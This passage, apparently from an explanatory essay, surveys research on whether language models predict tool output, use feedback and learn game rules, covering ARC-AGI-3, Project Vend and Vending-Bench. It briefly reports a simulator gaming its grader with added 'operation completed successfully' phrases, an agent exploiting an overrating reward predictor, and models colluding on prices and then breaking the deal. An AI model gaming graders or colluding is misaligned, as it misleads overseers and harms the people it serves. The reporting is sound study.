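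The strongest evidence that a network can learn such rules comes from a small language called MicroPy. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a transformer that trained on MicroPy traces and predicted the steps of held-out tasks with 100 per cent accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 was given the language's source code and allowed to write its own simulator, but it was less accurate on a sample of 996 steps because its simulator differed in places from the real language.

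A low score on programs with swapped symbols shows that a model works out consequences, or guesses them, using the symbols' usual meanings. It doesn't show that the model can't work out consequences. The standard Python interpreter does more than imitate what programmers write, yet it would also fail almost every swapped program, because it would still add at every plus sign.

This result still matters to critics of language models because a system with fixed rules is reliable only where those rules hold. People can learn from one sentence that the plus sign now means minus. Most of the models from 2024 and 2025 could repeat that sentence correctly and still not act on it, much as chatbots that knew a car must be at the car wash still recommended walking there.

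Meta's tests of CWM's traces used ordinary Python, so they don't show how CWM would handle a changed rule. CWM's training may have made the problem worse, since a plus sign between two numbers adds them in nearly all of those 120 million functions. The redefined plus sign from the start of this section would be a simple test, because it is legal Python. A model that had learned the language's rules, including that programmers may redefine its symbols, would predict that the program prints 7.

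## Predicting what a tool, website or terminal will return

In Sutton's view, the next token is what a language model should say, not a prediction of what the world will give back. This describes a chatbot's reply well enough, but it fits an agent's work less well, because an agent and its environment (the terminal, website or other software it acts on) take turns adding text to the same record. After the agent writes a command, the next text in the record is whatever the terminal prints. A model asked to continue from there has to predict that output, and anyone can check the prediction by running the command.

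Several groups have tested models in this way. They give a model the history of a session and the agent's latest action, have it write the next observation (the text that the environment returns), and compare this with the real one. The model is then estimating

P(next observation | history, action)

which is the formula for a world model with the observation in place of the state. An observation usually shows only part of the state. A directory listing, for example, gives the names of some files but not their contents.

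Pretraining gives language models some practice at predicting what programs return. Text on the web includes server logs, installation transcripts, sample output in manuals and error messages pasted into forums. People chose to post these passages, but programs produced them, so a network that learns to predict them learns something about what programs do. Zhu (2026) adds in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that next-token prediction can train a model to choose an action, predict its result or infer which action led to a result, depending on what comes first in a passage.

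### Five text environments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how far this practice goes. (They are not the researchers behind the Othello or car wash studies.) They used five environments that work entirely through text. ALFWorld is a simulated household, SciWorld a set of simple science experiments, TextWorld a text adventure game and WebShop an imitation online shop. StableToolBench returns the output of many different software services. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real observation exactly. These are the percentages correct:

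| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

The low scores are hard to interpret because a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the real output exactly. GPT-5's score on TextWorld rose from 9.2 to 44.3 per cent when it was given three examples. A model can learn how the game words its replies from three examples, but not many of its rules. GPT-5 therefore probably failed many predictions without the examples because it didn't know the wording.

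After fine-tuning on 40,000 recorded episodes for each environment, a model with only 7 billion weights predicted the household and laboratory environments almost perfectly. Li and colleagues also helped it by providing a full description of each environment's starting state, which can include things the agent hasn't seen yet, such as the contents of a closed drawer. They couldn't do this for TextWorld or WebShop, where the scores were lower.

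### Qwen-AgentWorld

In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released a much broader model of this kind, described in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). It predicts observations in seven domains: calls to software tools, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. For the last three, it uses text descriptions of the screen, not images. The larger version has 397 billion weights and the smaller one has 35 billion.

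The team collected more than 10 million records of agents and environments interacting. Most of the controlled data came from its own machines, and some came from public recordings of terminal sessions and logs of tool calls. Training had three stages:

- Continued pretraining on these records, along with reference texts on subjects such as law and medicine. This stage mostly skipped observations that merely repeated the agent's input.
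- Fine-tuning on 7,094 examples in which the model reasons in writing before it predicts.
- Reinforcement learning on predictions. Nine-tenths of the reward came from a language model that graded them, and one-tenth from programs that checked specific facts.

In one published example, an agent runs a Python script and the model predicts that it will stop with an out-of-memory error during one-hot encoding. This operation replaces a column of categories with a separate column for each category, and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the table has 2 million rows, the column contains 50,000 different customer codes, and each entry in the new array takes 8 bytes. The array then needs

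2,000,000 × 50,000 × 8 bytes = 800 billion bytes

or 800 gigabytes, so the script will fail on a machine with 16. If the column held 50 countries instead, the array would need 0.8 gigabytes and the script would run. The command is the same in both cases, and the number of categories may have appeared only once, many steps earlier.

Predicting the exact text of the error is harder. NumPy, the usual Python library for arrays, reports the size of the array it couldn't create, which here would be 745 GiB (the same amount in units of 2³⁰ bytes). A model that had learned only what such errors look like could write a convincing message with the wrong number.

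In another example, which includes the model's reasoning, an agent requests data from a web server on its own machine and passes the reply to a program that formats it. This command normally prints neatly formatted data. The model worked out that the software needed to run the server was missing, so the server had never started and nothing would answer the request. The download program was set to suppress error messages, so the formatting program would receive empty input and stop with a particular error. The team chose these examples to show the model at its best, but they show predictions that depend on the state of the machine rather than on what usually follows the command.

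### Plausible output and correct output

To measure performance more generally, the team built a test from 2,170 moments in real sessions, mostly with Claude models as the agents. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real observation and graded its format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism and completeness. The standard it applied depended on the content:

- Results that the session determines, such as a calculation or the text of a file the agent wrote earlier, had to match exactly.
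- Things already on the machine, such as software versions and old files, only had to be plausible and in the right format.
- Times, process numbers and memory addresses only had to be possible values.

This is a reasonable way to grade a simulator, since no model could predict the process number a particular machine will assign. But the overall score mixes correct content with plausible form. Zuo and colleagues therefore also wrote programs to check whether a model reproduces errors, keeps track of earlier changes and follows special instructions about the simulation.

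| Model | Graded predictions (out of 100) | Programmed checks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion weights | 58.7 | 67.1 |
| The Qwen3.5 model it started from | 54.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35 billion weights | 56.4 | 57.3 |
| The Qwen3.5 model it started from | 47.7 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | 70.7 |

The larger Qwen-AgentWorld beat GPT-5.4 by less than half a point on the graded predictions but lost to it by almost six points on the programmed checks. The abstract's claim that it "significantly outperforms existing frontier models" is therefore too strong. The programmed checks are harder to pass with plausible but invented output, although some of them test whether a model follows instructions rather than whether it predicts well.

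The general models' scores matter more to Sutton's argument than the ranking does. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were not sold as simulators, but they predicted what software would return about as well as a model built to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so we can't tell from the scores how much of this ability came from ordinary text and how much from records of agents at work.

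No model predicted facts well. The best score on web search was 37.8, compared with 68.5 on software engineering and 70.1 on tool calls. During the smaller model's reinforcement learning, its grade for factual accuracy rose only from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5 and remained the lowest of the five grades. Improvement in format had nearly levelled off after 90 training steps, and improvement in consistency after about 250.

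Another experiment also suggests that some of the gains were in form. The team used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model, which had no prior world-model training, on terminal sessions alone. Its score rose by 14.2 points on terminals and 11.8 on web search, and the improvements began within ten steps. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the model had learned how environments behave in general. That may be partly true, but terminal sessions can't have taught it what a search engine would find, so it probably also learned what kind of answer gets a high score.

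The grader also caused a more obvious problem. During training, the model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predicted output because they raised its grade. The team reduced this by requiring exact matches where possible and by using the programmed checks, whose results such phrases couldn't change.

### Learning from observations during agent training

Agents usually learn nothing directly from the observations they receive in training. Training on outcomes favours successful attempts, but the loss (the quantity that training reduces) counts only the tokens the agent wrote, not the terminal output it read. Sutton's description fits this kind of training well, because the model never has to predict what the terminal will print and a surprising result does not in itself change the weights.

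Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, put the observations back:

total loss = loss on actions + 0.05 × loss on observations

The loss on each observation token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the terminal printed. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so surprising output changes the weights more than expected output does, even when the attempt fails. This is useful because most attempts fail. The smallest model often succeeded in fewer than 15 per cent of its attempts, and with the usual method, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

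Shrivastava and colleagues trained three models with and without the extra term, then tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks. Each model made 445 attempts, five per task.

| Starting model | Successes without observation loss | Successes with observation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12 (2.7%) | 23 (5.2%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 (5.2%) | 48 (10.8%) |
| Qwen3-8B, already trained on expert demonstrations | 34 (7.6%) | 35 (7.9%) |

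The success rate roughly doubled for two of the models, but from a very low level, and barely rose for the third. On 100 easier tasks like those used in training, all three improved by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

The same study found that an agent can get much better at its tasks without getting better at predicting their results. Ordinary reward training raised Qwen3-8B's success on the easier tasks from 34.2 to 54.9 per cent, but barely changed its loss on observations from another model's sessions. That loss was about 0.29 without the extra term and 0.07 with it, equivalent to typical probabilities of 75 and 93 per cent for the correct token. On less familiar tasks, the extra term lowered the loss only from 0.46 to 0.32. The probabilities make prediction look easier than it is, because terminal output repeats many names and commands already in the record.

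Shrivastava and colleagues also switched off the rewards and continued training on observations alone. At best, this raised success by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and 5.2 on a mixed set, after they removed sessions with malformed commands. On a third set, success fell by 3.9 points. So a model can sometimes improve from consequences without being told whether it succeeded. But too much weight on observations does harm, because when the researchers multiplied the observation part of the loss by 0.2 instead of 0.05, some agents ended up in sessions whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

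Some output is unpredictable for reasons that have nothing to do with how the environment works. A shop's website may return random product codes, and a model that trains hard on them wastes effort. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, changed the loss on each observation token from −log p to 1 − p. This changes how strongly the token pushes on the model's output:

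| Probability given to the real token | Push with −log p | Push with 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

With the new loss, tokens to which the model gave a very low probability have hardly any effect on training. This keeps product codes from dominating, but the model also learns little from real surprises about how the environment works, because they get low probabilities too. Sutton wants a system that changes when something unexpected happens, whereas this loss is designed to weaken the response to the most unexpected outcomes.

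Adding the observation loss nevertheless produced better agents. With a standard form of reinforcement learning, it raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's success rate from 70.0 to 77.9 per cent in ALFWorld and from 60.6 to 68.6 per cent in WebShop. The gains were usually smaller for agents that were already strong; a 7-billion-weight model trained with a better method went from 90.8 to 91.8 per cent in ALFWorld.

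In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta and Ohio State University used predictions earlier, before any reward training. Agents trained only on expert demonstrations never find out what happens when they do something else. So at each step of a recorded demonstration, the agent tried several actions other than the expert's and learned to predict the result of each. An agent learning to book flights, for example, might enter an invalid date and learn to predict the error message. After this stage, the agent trained on the expert's actions. Across eight environments, agents with this extra experience did better than those trained only on demonstrations, and could match them with half as many demonstrations or fewer.

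### Using predictions to act

An agent could also predict the result of an action before deciding whether to take it. WebDreamer (2024) was one of the first systems to do this on websites, using a language model to simulate the pages. Li and colleagues tested a simple version in WebShop, where an agent can't undo a purchase. Before the agent bought anything, their fine-tuned model predicted whether the purchase would complete the task. If the prediction was no, the agent kept shopping. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7 to 33.3 per cent, but GPT-5's rose only from 51.0 to 53.3. Allowing 50 checks reduced both gains.

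The Qwen team looked for a similar effect inside a single model. It trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict observations, but not to act, and then tested it as an agent. The model's success rate rose from 33.3 to 39.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 64.5 to 67.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The predictions it made in its reasoning about what would happen next were right 78.3 per cent of the time, up from 69.9 per cent.

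One of the terminal tasks was to set up a mailing list. Before training, the model expected a routing setting to be enough to deliver the mail, and it ran out of time trying variations. After training, it predicted that the mail server would reject an unknown recipient before checking the routing. The model added the address to the list of known recipients, and the task succeeded.

This supports the idea that better predictions lead to better actions. But the experiment compared the trained model only with the model it started from, and reinforcement learning on an unrelated reasoning task might have produced part of the same gain.

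The team also used Qwen-AgentWorld as a practice environment for other agents, and one agent learned to search better even though the facts it practised on were invented. In that experiment, Qwen-AgentWorld made up fictional worlds and returned search results from them. The agent's score on WideSearch, a test of real web research, rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6. Qwen-AgentWorld had instructions to hold back full answers, so the first agent learned to open more pages, which probably explains much of its advantage.

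The simulator needed enough information about the situation for practice to help. Practice on simulated software tools lowered an agent's score on one test, Tool Decathlon, from 32.4 to 31.5. When the team gave the simulator details of the hidden state and of how each tool should respond, practice raised the score from 32.4 to 36.1.

### Long simulations and unknown facts

Errors can build up when a model simulates a whole session, as they did in the orbit predictions. The fine-tuned model in the WebShop tests predicted 79 per cent of single observations exactly. If the errors were independent, it would get ten in a row right only

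0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.09

or 9 per cent of the time. But not every error matters, since a wrong description of a product does no harm if the agent never considers buying it. Li and colleagues therefore measured the practical effect. They had agents carry out tasks inside the simulation and then repeated the same actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, these repeated actions succeeded 96 per cent as often as the agents did when they worked in the real environment from the start. The figure was 91 per cent in SciWorld, 92 in TextWorld and 67 in WebShop.

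GPT-4o's figure for WebShop was only 56 per cent, but it rose to nearly 100 when the simulation began with real search results. The model had evidently learned how the shop works, and its main problem was that it did not know what was in stock.

The simulators had trained on sessions by GPT-4o, and they made more errors with weaker agents because those agents took odd, unfamiliar actions. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, the figure for GPT-4o-mini rose from 49 to 81 per cent when the training sessions came from four different agents.

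Better training can't supply a fact that is nowhere in the model's data or the session. If an agent opens a private file for the first time, the model can only guess the contents, and the Qwen team's graders accept a plausible guess. Other results follow from known facts but are too laborious to work out in writing, such as the output of a random-number generator with a known starting value. In one such case, Qwen-AgentWorld wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't calculate the numbers and produced output in the right format instead. The model's guesses can still satisfy constraints. Two identical files must have the same checksum, a long code calculated from a file's contents, and the model gave them the same one.

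Predictions can also become less reliable when an agent trains on them. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to propose changes to the way other language models train. They estimated that testing 25,600 proposals would take more than a million hours on AI chips and cost over $16 million. Instead, they had another language model predict the benefit of each proposal from records of 100 real experiments, and used its predictions to reward the agent. As the agent learned, its proposals moved away from those in the records and towards ones that the predictor overrated. A predictor with a fixed set of records eventually ranked the proposals worse than chance. Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by periodically running some of the highest-ranked proposals and adding the real results to the records.

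## Whether models change course after an error or a loss

An agent that mispredicts what a tool will return usually gets immediate feedback, such as a terminal error or a rejected order on a website. Sutton's complaint that language models do not change when surprised refers to their weights. His critics point out that a model can still act differently in its next step. Experiments can measure whether that step is better and how long the improvement lasts.

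A model may ignore an observation and repeat an action that just failed, misread the observation and change course for the wrong reason, or act on it correctly for a while and then forget it. Repeating the observation just before the next decision should keep the model from forgetting it, but a model that misread an observation once will probably misread it again.

### Rechecking without new information

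By 2023 several groups had reported that language models could fix their own mistakes if someone asked them to look again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on outside help. They had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again with the review in view, for up to two rounds. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, which offers five possible answers to everyday questions. These are the percentages correct:

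| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of review | Review stops once the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday questions | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday questions | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

For the last column, the researchers checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the process as soon as the model was right, so it could not go on to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Without this stopping rule, every score fell. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to correct a wrong one.

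Even the gains in the last column owe little to the reviews. A model that got an everyday question wrong and then picked at random among the options it hadn't tried would succeed within two more attempts half the time:

1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2

Random picks would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent, close to the 89.7 per cent it reached. They would have raised GPT-4's score from 82.0 to 91.0 per cent, well above the 85.5 per cent it reached.

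Having several copies of a model criticise one another did not solve the problem either. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated, using nine responses per question, got 83.0 per cent of the maths problems right, while a majority vote over nine separate answers was right on 88.2 per cent.

These scores are out of date, since developers have trained later models to reason at length and revise as they go, but the failure still shows a limit of self-correction. Checking an answer again adds no new facts, so it helps only if the model is better at judging answers than at producing them.

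### What an error message adds

An error message does bring in new facts. Suppose an agent writes two lines of Python to total the prices in a shop's stock list, using a helper function that reads one column of a file:

```
prices = read_column("stock.csv", "price")
total = sum(prices)
```

The code looks fine, but running it prints this:

```
TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'str'
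```

Python's `sum` starts from the whole number 0 and adds each item in turn. The message means that it met a string, such as the characters "2.50", which Python can't add to a number. Nothing in the two lines reveals this, because it depends on what the helper function returns. The agent therefore converts each item to a number first:

```
total = sum(float(p) for p in prices)
```

The second run gets further and stops with a different error:

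```
ValueError: could not convert string to float: '2,50'
```

Someone has typed a comma instead of a decimal point, so the agent should replace commas with points before converting. If the message had ended in `'n/a'`, the price would be missing, and the agent should either leave it out and report the gap, or ask.

The two endings make a paired test. People have posted this error on forums many times, and one common fix is to skip every value that won't convert. This removes the error in both cases, but with `'2,50'` it also drops a real price from the total. So the fact that the program now runs is weak evidence that the agent understood what went wrong.

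### Feedback Friction

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models gain from feedback of different quality. A model attempts a question and, if it is wrong, receives feedback and tries again, up to ten times. It can see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The simplest feedback is "The answer is wrong!" For the most detailed feedback, GPT-4.1 mini reads the correct answer, and the worked solution if there is one, and explains where the attempt went wrong. A filter masks the final answer if the explanation reveals it.

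Llama 4 Maverick scored much higher when feedback included explanations than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, it reached 73.3 per cent with explanations, a gain of 26.7 points. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, it reached 96.5 per cent, a gain of 10.6 points.

Llama 4 Maverick's lower score, about 86 per cent on GPQA, is more revealing because a model that never repeated a rejected option would have scored 100 per cent by the fourth attempt. On other multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues found that models often returned to the same one or two options after feedback that they were wrong. This is the clearest case of models failing to use feedback, since the earlier rejections were still in the prompt.

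Jiang and colleagues also estimated the accuracy each model would have reached if it had used all the explanations properly. Every model levelled off below this target on most tasks, usually after two to four attempts. The best models finished 15 to 25 per cent below it on AIME and 3 to 8 per cent below on GPQA. Results were worst on an invented kind of multiplication that applies base-16 rules to ordinary numbers, where no model passed 20 per cent. The two Claude models learned to do standard five-digit multiplication almost perfectly with the same kind of help. As with the swapped symbols in C⋆, the models did much worse when the rules contradicted familiar ones.

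A grading model classified the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got right by the cause of the failure. Depending on the test, it attributed up to 31 per cent of them to faulty feedback and 63 to 100 per cent to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was sound but Claude still did not use it correctly. That label covers both ignoring the feedback and misunderstanding it. The 100 per cent figure, for AIME, is based on very few problems.

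Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause and mostly eliminated candidates:

- Models did not resist more on familiar subjects, which the researchers measured by how often people view the relevant Wikipedia pages.
- Problems that need more steps of reasoning did not produce noticeably more resistance.
- Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions themselves are not the whole explanation.

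The missing correlations make these explanations less likely, but the samples were fairly small, so the explanations aren't quite ruled out. To force variety, the researchers drew 25 answers at each attempt and discarded any the model had already tried. This raised accuracy somewhat, but it still fell short of the target.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the feedback was advice from another model rather than an observation from an environment. An agent that sees its own program crash gets less explanation than such advice would give, but it also has less reason to doubt the feedback.

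### When a belief should survive an observation

Keeping a belief after contrary evidence is sometimes right. How far an observation should move a model depends on how often that observation would appear if the belief were true:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | belief true) / P(observation | belief false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is 99 per cent sure (odds of 99 to 1) that a Python function accepts a certain option, but Python rejects the option when the agent calls the function. If Python would reject a valid option only once in 10,000 calls, and would always reject an invalid one, the odds fall to 99 × 0.0001, or about 0.01 to 1. The agent should now be about 99 per cent sure that it was wrong. If the contrary evidence were instead a forum post, and posts like it are wrong one time in ten, the odds would fall only to 9.9 to 1, and the agent should still be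 about 91 per cent sure of its original belief.

A careful reasoner should give up a belief much more readily when a program contradicts it than when a stranger does. It should also resist correction most when it is most confident. Jiang and colleagues looked for this second pattern, measuring confidence by the probabilities that models gave to the tokens of their first answers, and did not find it. Confident answers to multiplication problems were no harder to correct than less confident ones.

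They cite earlier work suggesting that models may struggle to accept information that contradicts what they already know. One example is *ClashEval* (2024) by Wu, Wu and Zou, which set models' prior knowledge against outside evidence. But this is hard to show with ordinary facts, because the experimenter rarely knows how strongly a model believes something or how much it should trust the source. It is easier in a world with new rules, where everything the model believes about the rules must come from what it sees or from wrongly likening them to something else.

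### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test of this kind, made up of short computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls. Later levels combine what the player should have learned.

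The designers tried to make precedent useless. The games contain no words, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go", and are designed not to resemble existing games or one another. The designers rule out guessing by checking that a million random moves will not beat any level after the first.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, and thinking doesn't count as an action. According to *VISTA* (2026), a player who finishes a level in as many actions as the human baseline gets 100 per cent for it. Using fewer actions earns up to 115 per cent, using more earns partial credit, and an unfinished level scores nothing. Later levels count for more, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished. For example, if six levels had weights from 1 to 6, a player who finished only the first three could score at most 6/21, or 29 per cent.

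The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, from tests with about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's count. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, under that baseline, one unlucky early choice could ruin a good player's score.

At least two people have solved each game, but a typical person scores below 100 per cent because many players leave levels unfinished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the 25 public games.

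### Misreading the game

When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings from May to find out why. The models usually noticed what their actions did but drew the wrong conclusions.

In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth step that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two facts into a method for painting the target pattern. GPT-5.5 treated a different game as Breakout, in which a bat and ball knock out bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea. Both models repeatedly compared the games to Tetris, Pong, Frogger and other titles. This is a clear case of reasoning from precedent, because the models guessed the rules from what the screen resembled, and the game itself did not support those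 guesses.

Success could also mislead models. Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was simple enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. It had treated the win as evidence for its theory, although a different theory explained the win equally well.

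### Forgetting the game

OpenAI found another cause in July. In the foundation's standard set-up, the software deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol so that it kept its earlier reasoning, and so that the record was summarised instead of cut when it grew too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The weights and the games were the same in both runs, so much of what had looked like an inability to learn was loss of memory. Some of the misreadings in the May recordings may have the same cause, since a model that can't see why it rejected an idea may well return to it.

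OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the foundation has since found larger effects in its own tests. For ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, it ran the model with both set-ups. On the setting for little reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent with the standard one and 98.0 with the one that preserves its reasoning. These are the best scores for several models in 2026:

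| Model | Date of report | Standard set-up (%) | Past reasoning kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | July | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | |

The December figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 per cent, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November.

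The standard set-up lets a model write notes for itself, so a low score still partly reflects poor judgement about what to write down. The foundation now reports both results.

### Learning the rules from surprises

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. In its notes, it recorded the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the moves it planned, using a shorthand it made up for each game.

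In another set-up, the model could also run code. While playing a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and patrol movements as it encountered them. Another program compared the predictions with what the game displayed. Together, these programs came close to the kind of world model that LeCun calls for.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had built this method into their software in July. Their system has a model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and revise it when a prediction fails. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, it scored 99 per cent on the public games, when the best score in the standard set-up was 13.3 per cent. The score was raised partly by rerunning any game that scored below 80 per cent with the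 stronger model and keeping the better result. Even so, the gain suggests that these models could use a failed prediction well if they were made to check for one.

These results call for caution because, as the foundation itself argues, developers can weaken a benchmark by generating huge numbers of similar tasks and training on them. It suspects that this happened to its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 once used their colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. If developers trained later models on many invented games, those models may have learned how such games tend to work, which would be a more general kind of precedent. A model would still have to discover the rules of each new game by acting, because it could not learn what a particular key does from practice on other games.

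The other doubt is how far the ability extends. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepts that GPT-6 Astra builds symbolic world models. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls its robustness the key question and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The foundation similarly notes that in its games, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and every level has a definite end.

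### A shop that lost money

Running a business gives a model much less orderly feedback. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs gave the model, nicknamed Claudius, a starting balance and told it to make a profit. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat message. It could search the web, and it had a tool for keeping notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to read at once.

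The shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers talked it into discounts and free goods. Claudius also ignored feedback. When a customer pointed out that it was charging $3.00 for a drink that was free in the staff fridge next to the shop, it left the price unchanged. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells for $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

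The discounts are harder to classify. An employee asked why Claudius gave staff 25 per cent off when 99 per cent of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It had drawn the right conclusion from the objection, so a misreading doesn't explain the reversal. It may have lost track of the decision as messages accumulated, or it may have remembered the decision and still agreed when the next customer asked. Anthropic names both memory and the model's training to be helpful as likely causes.

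### What tools and procedures changed

Anthropic's follow-up that December, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a more successful shop. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. By the end, the business rarely had a losing week and had opened in New York and London.

Several of the changes gave the model relevant facts when it needed them. The inventory always showed what each item had cost, and separate software kept track of customers and orders. Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made prices higher and waits longer but more realistic. Anthropic considers these compulsory procedures among the most effective changes and compares them to institutional memory. The clause that Li and colleagues added to the car wash questions worked in a similar way, by stating a fact that the model was failing to use.

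Adding a supervisor helped much less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, another copy of the same model, and instructed it to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. The second copy tended to make the same mistakes as the first. Similarly, the models in the 2023 experiments gained little from reviewing their own answers.

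Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because the models, the tools and the instructions all changed over the same months, and staff had also grown tired of haggling. It is clearer that the losses changed the business mostly through people at Anthropic and Andon Labs, who saw where the shop lost money, worked out why, and changed the software and the instructions.

Claudius and its chief executive responded well to clear corrections in words. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, but the chief executive cancelled the plan after an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. A falling balance is a vaguer signal because it could come from low prices, unsold stock or theft, and it appears long after the decision that caused it.

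### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which models can be compared under similar conditions. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries may fail and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000, a calculated figure that no person has earned by playing through the year.

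In a competitive version of the vending simulation from the summer of 2026, three models ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon charged less than that itself.

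The two amounts are not directly comparable because competition drives down profits, but the models' results were also a small fraction of the estimate in the version without competitors, according to Epoch AI. These scores do not show the cause. A model might fail to notice that a price is wrong, notice but draw the wrong conclusion, or never think of trying a better price. Distinguishing these explanations would require studying the recordings, as the foundation did for its games.

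### What lasts after the session

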